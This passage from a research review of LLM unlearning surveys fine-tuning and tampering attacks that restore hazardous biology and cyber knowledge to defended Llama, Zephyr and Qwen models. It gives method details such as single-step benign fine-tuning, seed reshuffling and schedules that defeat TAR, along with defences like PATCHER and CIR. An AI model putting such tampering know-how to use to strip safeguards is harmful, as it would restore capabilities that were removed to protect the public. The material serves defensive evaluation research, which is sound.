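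TAR gained only eight points. Che and colleagues consider this unremarkable in a model that had lost so much else, and Casper and colleagues report that defences which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of a model's knowledge and fluency. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because GradDiff's model wrote just as badly and fine-tuning still brought it back to 0.67.

### How little fine-tuning was needed

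According to the main text of the paper, every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine configurations listed in the appendix used 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. Some of the highest recovered scores may therefore come from these longer runs.

The discrepancy matters little, because one of the shortest attacks, a single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages totalled at most about 33,000 tokens. As with Łucki and colleagues' ten harmless papers, that is too little text to have taught the model the answers.

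Fine-tuning also took less computation than searching for a good prompt. Che and colleagues counted between one and 16 forward passes through the model and as many backward passes for fine-tuning, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG, one of the automated searches.

### Other models, other settings

All 65 models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models might behave differently. Later evidence suggests that the main result also holds for other models. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B that had been unlearned with RMU, ELM or their own method, K-FADE. K-FADE makes forget-set text less probable in a few large steps, each calculated to change the model's outputs on the retain set as little as possible. Fine-tuning on biology papers for 200 steps restored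 nearly all the WMDP-Bio accuracy with all three methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also restored it for RMU and ELM, but K-FADE was more resistant. Dang and colleagues had earlier found that Wikipedia text did not restore an RMU model.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covers more models, but it tests for compliance with harmful requests rather than for hazardous knowledge. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings of each attack per model, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. The 21 included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by circuit breaking, LAT and TAR. This shows that refusals are fragile across several model families, but a model that complies with a question about pathogens may not be able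 to answer it correctly.

The ranking of the methods is much less certain than the finding that they fail. Gandikota and colleagues also applied RMU and RepNoise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their WMDP-Bio scores before any attack were 46.2% and 59.9%, while Che and colleagues got 26% and 29%. Differences that large must come mostly from how each team tuned the methods. A gap of a few points between two methods in the table could easily disappear with other settings.

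The scoring has the weakness that Feng and colleagues pointed out, since a model can choose the right letter without being able to write a correct explanation. The attack data is also a limitation, because the biology papers came from the same WMDP collections that researchers use for unlearning, and some of the test questions are based on papers in the forget set. An attacker might not have such well-matched material. The single step on harmless papers suggests that they wouldn't need it to raise a test score, but it doesn't show how much they would need to get practical help from the model.

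### A conservative test for closed models

An evaluator who tries a thousand prompts learns only that the model is at least as dangerous as its worst answer, and someone may find a more effective prompt after release. Che and colleagues compare the problem to structural engineering, where designers plan for loads several times greater than a building is expected to bear. Fine-tuning is like the excessive load because it gives the tester more power than a user of a closed model will have.

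This works only if fine-tuning recovers at least as much as prompts do, and it nearly always did. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack whose details it kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

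So if fine-tuning gets little out of a model, there is good reason to expect that prompts will also get little out of it, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. Casper (2025) argues in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that resistance to small fine-tuning attacks could support a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release) for a closed model.

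A model can fail the fine-tuning test and still resist prompts. Circuit breaking fails the test badly, at 0.66, but no prompt got its model above 0.28. That might reasonably satisfy a company that keeps its weights private. Every method that left the model usable failed the test, so it would not have helped the company choose between them.

Milder tampering is better for that purpose. Pruning, benign fine-tuning and changes to the activations tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks did, so they can indicate which of two models is more vulnerable. The attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses, since three weighted combinations of the eleven attack results account for 89% of the variation between models. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result from a prompt, allowing tampering among the four raised the correlation modestly, from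 0.77 to 0.83.

The safety margin disappears in some cases. A separate experiment tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine, but it did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack by Haize Labs that takes several turns of conversation. Users of closed models can hold long conversations, so comparing fine-tuning only with single prompts may make the fine-tuning test look better than it is. Results on one test may also not carry over to another. The increase in a model's WMDP-Bio score after tampering poorly predicted its performance on a different biology test from the UK institute.

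Fine-tuning directly threatens a closed model only if the company lets customers fine-tune it, and in that case the company can respond. Li and colleagues had suggested, but not tested, repeating the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues tested a version that takes little compute. They stored the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, and added it to the weights of the fine-tuned model. This lowered the WMDP-Bio score again, even for models fine-tuned on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE.

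## TAR, a method trained to withstand fine-tuning

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks before its release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reported that TAR withstood most of the real attacks tried, each lasting hundreds of steps. Other researchers then broke it with small changes to those attacks, and found that TAR damages many of the model's ordinary skills.

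### Simulating the attacker

The first of TAR's two stages installs an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a relative of RMU called Random Mapping, which gives each token its own random target direction and works on every layer. Used alone, this safeguard lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy to 61.6% on average.

The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It has 750 rounds, each with four steps:

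1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals during this attack, test the copy on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it worse at predicting that text.
4. Discard the copy and apply the change to the original weights, together with a second change that protects ordinary skills.

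The whole procedure looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here attack(θ) is the weights that a simulated attack produces from θ, and E is the average over the attacks in the training set. D_TR is the hazardous text used for testing, and D_retain is the text on which the model should stay the same. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model still fails on hazardous text. L_retain adds the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had at the start of the second stage. The two λs weight these losses, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

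L_TR is the negative of the entropy of the model's predictions, so lowering it raises the entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, equal probabilities give an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, the maximum is 11.76, reached when every token is equally likely.

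Tamirisa and colleagues also tried raising the attacker's prediction loss directly, as earlier work had done. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps. When they raised entropy instead, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the end of a 64-step attack takes too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement. Suppose a model has one weight, now at 1.0, and an attack moves it to 1.6. At 1.6 the slope of L_TR is 0.5, and at 1.0 the slope of L_retain is −0.3. The combined slope is 4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.7, so with a step size of 0.1 the starting weight moves to 0.83. If the next attack also adds 0.6, it ends at 1.43, where L_TR is lower. A real attack would take a somewhat different path from the new starting point,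 so the training has to simulate a new one each round. Over 750 rounds, this requires 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

### The developers' results

The first version of the paper, from 2024, reported tests against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version reports 26 attacks on the biology model and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity models, all 500 steps long. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the training text, the step size, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and whether the attack changed all the weights or used LoRA. They ran each attack three times on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages over all the attacks. General accuracy is the MMLU score without the subjects closest to the one removed.

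| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP with RMU, before → after attack | WMDP with TAR, before → after attack | General accuracy, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR does far better than RMU on these averages, but its biology results varied widely between attacks. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or lower, while four raised it to at least 60%. The most successful reached 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. Two of those four attacks used LoRA, and the other two used a step size that none of the simulated attacks had used.

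TAR lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average, compared with one or two points for RMU. Developers can choose a milder setting. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biology model had a general accuracy of 62.5%, and its average WMDP-Bio score after attack was 39.9%.

Tamirisa and colleagues mention another drawback. Attacks that failed to restore the hazardous knowledge usually ruined the model's general accuracy. They consider this the attacker's problem, which is fair for a real attacker, but a biologist who fine-tuned the model on papers that overlapped with the forget set could ruin it by accident. Fine-tuning on a more distant subject was safe in their test. Training on economics texts raised the biology model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP-Bio score by only two points.

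Another version of TAR, designed to preserve a model's refusals, was less successful. After fine-tuning, attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

### What changed in the re-test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the biology version of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards noise. They used the models the developers had released and started from the developers' own code.

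They first changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks they repeated failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of the five runs passed 60% for all three attacks. The reported figures were within the range of the new ones, so the original results were real, but an attacker could do much better by trying a few more times. RepNoise had the same weakness. At two of the three step sizes, its worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model.

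The original tests had missed this variation because of faults in the code. The RepNoise attack always used the examples in the same order. In TAR's tests, a software library had overridden the random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffling), so the attacks used orders already used in the model's training. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed and corrected the fault, then found that TAR consistently withstood attacks of 500 steps, while results at 1,000 steps depended on the order.

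When Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard program, the attacks became more reliable against both defences. The RepNoise code had computed the attacker's loss partly on padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long, which may have weakened the attack. About three quarters of the RepNoise test questions had also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

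A different training schedule made attacks on TAR even more successful without noticeably more computation. Qi and colleagues found the reason in the first few steps, where the TAR model's gradients were enormous and the resulting updates seemed to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR may therefore have relied on much the same early explosion that the entropy loss was supposed to replace.

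TAR's measured performance also depended on the question format. The first TAR model the developers released scored near 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from the text it wrote, it scored over 45%, without any tampering. The developers traced this to biology text accidentally included in their retain set, and they released a second model without the problem.

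That second model often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also scored much lower than the original Llama on school mathematics problems (4.8%, down from 74.4%) and programming problems (21.1%, down from 54.7%). Its MMLU score again reflected little of the damage, falling by only about 11 points. On two tests of refusal, the model complied with more harmful requests than before, perhaps because the training had weakened its original tendency to refuse.

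This model's scores vary with tiny changes to the prompt, so they need to be read with care. Its MT-Bench score was 5.3 or 2.3 out of 10, depending on whether a single marker was included at the start of the text. This may partly explain why Che and colleagues found its writing so poor.

Fine-tuning on harmless text also brought back what TAR and RepNoise had supposedly removed, so both methods, like RMU, had mostly hidden the capability. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on the harmless biology texts from TAR's own retain set, the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy largely recovered. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to revive much of its compliance with harmful requests.

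The developers' claim in the published paper that TAR resists attacks for 500 steps partly survives the re-test, because Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000. Within 500 steps, TAR does seem to stop many attacks that would defeat RMU. But by the developers' own figures, it doesn't stop LoRA, one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model.

### A rating for safes

Qi and colleagues object to measuring security by averaging over attacks. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used LoRA. The average therefore gave little weight to the attacks that worked best, even though a real attacker would choose one of those.

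They recommend repeating each attack with different random seeds and reporting the defence's worst result. They also want evaluators to use well-tested training software, tailor attacks to the particular defence, and test a wide range of ordinary skills. Before anyone claims a model has unlearned something, they suggest asking the questions in other formats and fine-tuning the model on unrelated text to see whether the knowledge returns.

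A developer who can't test every kind of attack should make a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because buyers know what it covers, even though nobody thinks the safe is unbreakable. A similar claim about TAR, that it withstands 500 steps of full fine-tuning but not LoRA, would reassure few developers.

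### TAR in the benchmarks of 2026

Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models in TamperBench, including the developers' TAR model. They tried 40 settings of each attack, which addresses the complaint that developers try too few. TAR lowered the worst compliance score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76, the largest improvement among the five defended models. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

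Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average compliance score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful training examples. With tuned settings, a version of TAR cut compliance after that attack from 0.39 to 0.22 on one model. This protection could be useful against accidental damage, or for a fine-tuning service that filters most of what its customers upload.

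Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured hazardous knowledge instead of refusals, and followed models throughout an attack. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on biology texts and tested them every 100 steps. At each step t they multiplied two numbers and added up the results over time:

score = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

S, for safety, is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong. C, for capability, is its average accuracy on three general tests, and T is the length of the attack. The published scores only make sense if the integral is divided by T to give an average. Because S and C are multiplied, a model that is safe but useless still scores low.

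Take three imaginary models, tested at the start, middle and end of an attack. Each cell gives safety times capability.

| Model | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, loses its protection early | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.285 |
| B, loses its protection late | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.375 |
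| C, stays safe but breaks down | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.206 |

Model A averages (0.45 + 0.24)/2 = 0.345 over the first half and (0.24 + 0.21)/2 = 0.225 over the second, or 0.285 overall. Models A and B begin and end identically, so testing only before and after the attack could not distinguish them. The attack never recovers model C's biology knowledge, but model C scores lowest because it soon loses all its other abilities.

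TAR came last of the 11 models, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe this as safety at the expense of function, but the problem seems even worse. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio would give a safety of 0.75. The TAR model did worse than guessing on the dangerous questions and apparently on the harmless ones too, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer.

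The rest of the ranking is less informative. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first with 0.358, although nobody had tried to remove hazardous biology from it. An undefended Llama model scored 0.316, between models protected by latent adversarial training (0.321) and circuit breaking (0.297). These gaps are about as small as the 0.022 difference that Dahlgren and Muhamed got by changing the number of texts in each training step, and they used only 100 questions per test. General ability also raises a model's score, whether or not a defence affected that ability. The score would be more useful for comparing the same model before and after a defence is applied.

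### Attackers the defender did not simulate

TAR's training changes how the model behaves at the weights its simulated attacks reach. A longer or different kind of attack can end at weights where the training never tested the model, and where there is no particular reason for the protection to hold. For example, an attack that combined hazardous and harmless texts in sequence raised the WMDP-Bio accuracy of an early version of TAR to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training, that accuracy fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

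They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but that's true only before release. Afterwards, an attacker can study the finished weights and choose an attack that the training didn't cover, and the developer can no longer change anything.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that the problem extends well beyond TAR. They examined 15 defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who takes only a few steps or moves the weights only a short distance. They tested six of the defences, though not TAR, on four models with three step sizes each. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples for three passes through the data.

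All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release. This counts any increase, however small, but the average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest step size, all six defences ended within 0.013 of the undefended version. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defender can't rely on training for longer than the attacker, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack after seeing the model.

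Longer simulated attacks do help. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attack between 8 and 64 steps, the longer versions protected the model for longer against a real attack of 1,000 steps. In one such test of the final model, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never dropped below 7, although training had simulated only 64. The protection therefore extends some way beyond the number of steps simulated in training. The obstacle is computation, because simulating 1,000 steps in each of TAR's 750 rounds would take 750,000 steps, while the attacker needs to run only 1,000.

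*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates one long attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for many training steps. The loss is

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the prediction loss on safe responses and α sets the balance. The model therefore learns to respond safely both as released and after someone adds δ to its weights.

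The paper supports longer simulations with a bound on the error in the defender's updates, meaning how far they differ from the updates that would best protect against the real attack:

error ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, T_train is the number in the simulated one, and η is the step size. The other symbols are constants that describe the two losses. If the attacker takes 1,000 steps, simulating 500 instead of 64 cuts the difference in the second term from 936 to 500. Reusing δ adds only to the smaller terms, provided the defender doesn't reuse it for too long. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulation is. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the same texts and step size as the simulation, which a defender can't count on.

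In the experiments, PATCHER's resistance to fine-tuning depended on which harmful examples were used. When a small Qwen model was fine-tuned on one set, ordinary refusal training failed on 56.0% of the requests in a standard test, TAR on 91.2% and PATCHER on 18.2%. With a different set, PATCHER failed on 71.4% of the same requests, barely better than the 76.1% for ordinary refusal training.

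## Why forgotten material returns

Most of the evidence suggests that unlearning mainly changes features that hazardous and harmless text share. Further training on harmless text repairs those features, and the forgotten material returns with them. Researchers have used this idea to design methods that resist fine-tuning much better than RMU does. One of them, CIR, has also done well in another team's experiments.

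### Image classifiers with a retrained model for comparison

It is hard to tell how much recovery counts as a failure without a retrained model for comparison. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

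The researchers made each model forget 500 images, choosing the most unusual airplanes. A model can easily classify a typical picture of an airplane even if it has never seen that picture, so accuracy on typical pictures is a poor measure of forgetting. A model retrained without the 500 unusual images classified about half of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breaking, also brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to about 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on only the retained images, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same extra training, so the unlearned models must have kept information about the forgotten images.

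The result was similar with forgotten images from all ten classes, with other image collections and with a larger network. Recovery was a little weaker when the extra training used new images instead of the original retained ones.

### Distance and connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues found two measurements that helped predict which models would recover. One is the distance in weight space between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

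‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights)

If a model had only two weights and unlearning changed them from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

The other measurement, linear mode connectivity, concerns the models that lie on a straight line between the two:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θᵤ

Here α runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the unlearned model). At α = 0.5, the weights in the example are (1.15, 2.2). The original and unlearned models are linearly connected if all the models on the line between them work about as well as they do. If accuracy collapses partway along the line, a barrier separates them. Fine-tuning lowers the loss in small steps, so without a barrier the unlearned model can easily drift back toward the original.

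There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, but not between the original and the model produced by SCRUB. The methods whose forgotten material returned most easily had also changed the weights least. Methods with some resistance to recovery had moved the weights further, and a barrier had formed between the resulting models and the original.

The researchers built three new methods on these findings:

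- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with a loss that also rewards distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models to create a barrier.

The first two resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. CBFT did less well because it moved the weights only a short way, even though it created a large barrier. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than barrier size did. Adding Weight Dist Reg or CBFT as a second stage also made SCRUB and circuit breaking more resistant, while adding TAR did not.

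The most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on new images. The loss of accuracy could be worse for language models. An image classifier can recover from noise by training on its whole training set again, but a language model's training set may contain trillions of tokens.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the distance measure on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models, attacking each by fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Excluding the models made by their own method, it was −0.10. In the larger Llama, NPO moved the weights by 1.5 and a pruning method moved them by 192, yet the pruned model recovered about twice as much.

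Chen and colleagues argue that which weights change matters more than how much they change. Each weight in a layer multiplies one input, and its gradient is proportional to that input. If the input is zero on harmless text, training on harmless text can't change the weight, so an edit of any size to that weight will survive.

Their own score, FRAG, measures how much of an edit falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It correlated with recovery at −0.78, or −0.74 without their own method's models. However, FRAG mostly separates pruning from ordinary fine-tuning methods and is poor at ranking fine-tuning methods against each other.

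One unlearning method deletes the weights that matter most for the forget set. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on the retain set did not raise it again. The same training raised an RMU model's score from 47.9% back to 55.2%. But the deletions also lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Damage to shared representations

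A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways, such as losing the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of answering after "is". *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports that standard unlearning causes a good deal of this broader damage. In a small Llama model, unlearning the fact about Paris also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, judging by the overlap between the weight changes. More distant facts, such as that salt contains sodium, overlapped by about 10%.

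An attacker's training text will probably contain the word "is" and may well mention capitals, even if it doesn't mention Paris. Training on it repairs the model's general representations of these, and the fact about Paris becomes usable again.

CIR's developers looked for signs of this in 50 unlearning runs. They recorded each model's WMDP score when its loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attack undid the later progress but did not raise the score above its level at the 0.1% point. This fits the explanation well, though they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest one at which the pattern held.

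CIR is designed to remove the shared part before changing any weights. The update to a weight matrix is the product of the activations entering it and the gradients coming back. Suppose a token's activations are (5, 1), where the 5 represents "this sentence names a capital" and the 1 represents "France". An ordinary update would mostly change how the model handles capitals. CIR finds the directions common to many texts and removes them, leaving (0, 1), so the update affects only what is specific to France. It does the same to the gradients.

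According to the paper's abstract, CIR reduces post-attack accuracy over 30 times more than the best earlier method, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. In the results section, the reduction in accuracy is about 80 times larger for biology and 30 times larger for cybersecurity. These ratios are large because the earlier method barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 percentage points before it reaches the level of guessing, so a ratio of 80 means the earlier method lowered it by less than one point.

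The figure for disruption comes from the experiment's design, which made CIR stop when its loss on general text had risen by 0.1% but let the other methods continue to 3%. The looser limit favoured the other methods, which had barely lowered accuracy under the stricter one. Recovery was measured on only about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity questions.

An earlier method from some of the same researchers avoided damage one weight at a time. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two gradients for each weight, one for forgetting and one for preserving ordinary skills, and changed the weight only if both had the same sign. For example, if forgetting meant raising two weights, but preserving ordinary skills meant raising the first and lowering the second, MUDMAN would raise only the first.

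Like TAR, MUDMAN also computes its updates on a copy of the model that a simulated attacker has trained. It then rescales them so that unlearning doesn't slow down. It did 40% better than TAR, but the comparison used a simplified TAR that lacked its first stage, and the models had at most about a billion weights. The later experiments with CIR suggest that single weights are too small a unit to filter. Filtering them one by one left damage equal to 33% of the intended effect, compared with 5% for filtering whole rows and columns.

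### Large and small components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes much the same problem geometrically. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and much less along the many others, the minor components. In the paper's experiments, unlearning mostly moved activations along the dominant components, and a relearning attack often reversed over 90% of that movement. The attack reversed a smaller share of the movement along the minor components.

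A simplified mathematical model in the paper predicts this difference. After T steps of an attack, the share of the change along component k that the attack has reversed is roughly

1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. If c·σ_k² is 0.1, an attack of 50 steps reverses 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 5%. The derivation assumes that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant components as the forget set, which is likely for texts on the same subject.

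The researchers then changed the unlearning loss to ignore the dominant components, a technique called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). To check that the choice of components mattered, they also tried ignoring the same number of middle-ranking or random directions. The table shows percentage accuracy after the attack for models that already used CIR.

| Directions the loss ignores | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
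|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 37.2 |
| Dominant | 26.4 | 31.6 |
| Middle-ranking | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| Random | 29.7 | 37.6 |

Ignoring the dominant components was the only change that made a clear difference. MCU did little without CIR. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the score after the attack from 49.8% to 48.7% on biology and from 54.6% to 53.9% on cybersecurity. Filtering the weight updates therefore seems to matter more than changing the loss.

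Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), who developed CIR, found in *RepSelect* that shared representations are directly connected to dominant components. When they translated components of a Llama model's activations on hazardous biology into words, the dominant ones corresponded to general terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the", while minor ones corresponded to specialist details. Of the weight changes that a fine-tuning attack made within the components they analysed, 34% were in the top 50. Earlier unlearning methods put between 33% and 41% of their changes there, and RepSelect put about 6%.

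RepSelect weakens the dominant components of each update instead of removing them. After an attack, it lowered the probability of hazardous answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five earlier methods. This comparison is fairer than the one for CIR because every method had the same limit on disruption.

### Suppressed answers and blocked retrieval

Two other explanations address how a model can keep a fact without producing it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that unlearning makes some neurons suppress the answer but leaves the neurons that support it intact. They estimated the contribution of each neuron, meaning a single number in the activations, by multiplying its value by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that value.

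Suppose one neuron contributes +0.5 to the right answer and another −0.1. Erasing the fact would reduce the +0.5 to zero. Hiding it would keep the +0.5 and change the −0.1 to −0.6. The total is −0.1 either way, so the outputs look alike, but further training could easily undo the hiding. In most of the models tested, the negative contributions had grown more than the positive ones had shrunk.

Their method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with an added penalty for changing the negative contributions. They tested it on facts about celebrities in a Llama model with three billion weights. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the others from zero to 48.1% with plain gradient difference and to 14.8% with SSIUU. Training on 1,000 ordinary instructions instead raised it to 33.3% with gradient difference and 13.3% with SSIUU. NPO did nearly as well as SSIUU, at 18.3% in the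 first test and 18.6% in the second. Much of SSIUU's improvement over gradient difference therefore reflects the weakness of gradient difference.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied how a model retrieves a fact. An MLP block holds many value vectors, which researchers think store facts. For each token, the block computes a coefficient for every value vector, multiplies each vector by its coefficient and adds the results. A fact can therefore disappear because its value vector or that vector's coefficient has changed.

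In one experiment, researchers unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, from each of two models, then restored one part at a time from the original. A score of 1 meant that the model's predictions fully matched the original's again. Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, even though the model still used the value vectors it had after unlearning, so those vectors must have been largely intact. The 0.8 probably overstates how intact they were, because coefficients copied from the original model bring some of its knowledge with them.

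As the models forgot their target concepts, their answers to unrelated questions also changed. This suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms to retrieve different facts. If so, retraining on a few facts could restore access to many others.

### The form of the sentences

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes recovery mainly to syntax. The researchers took a Llama 2 model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of those authors. They then tried to recover the ten authors' full names with two kinds of training text. One kind contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and the other contained questions about the full names of different authors.

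They measured how alike two strings were by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on these name questions restored the forgotten names, while updates on the questions about the same authors had no effect.

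The researchers found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names. Training on the phrase with other authors restored it and brought back the names too. When the researchers rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

This is good evidence for a test with such rigid wording, but weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge in general. The paper also re-examines a conclusion from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that training on texts about the forgotten topic restores the most forgotten material. BLUR used more training steps for those texts. With equal steps, most of their advantage disappeared, and in a test about Harry Potter even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much.

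The paper attributes the filler's success to its similarity score of 0.18, close to the 0.19 for text about Harry Potter. But the score is based on character edits, which are a crude measure of syntax, and the filler shares no grammar with English questions. Its success fits better with the idea that almost any training can repair general damage.

### Forecasting recovery before an attack

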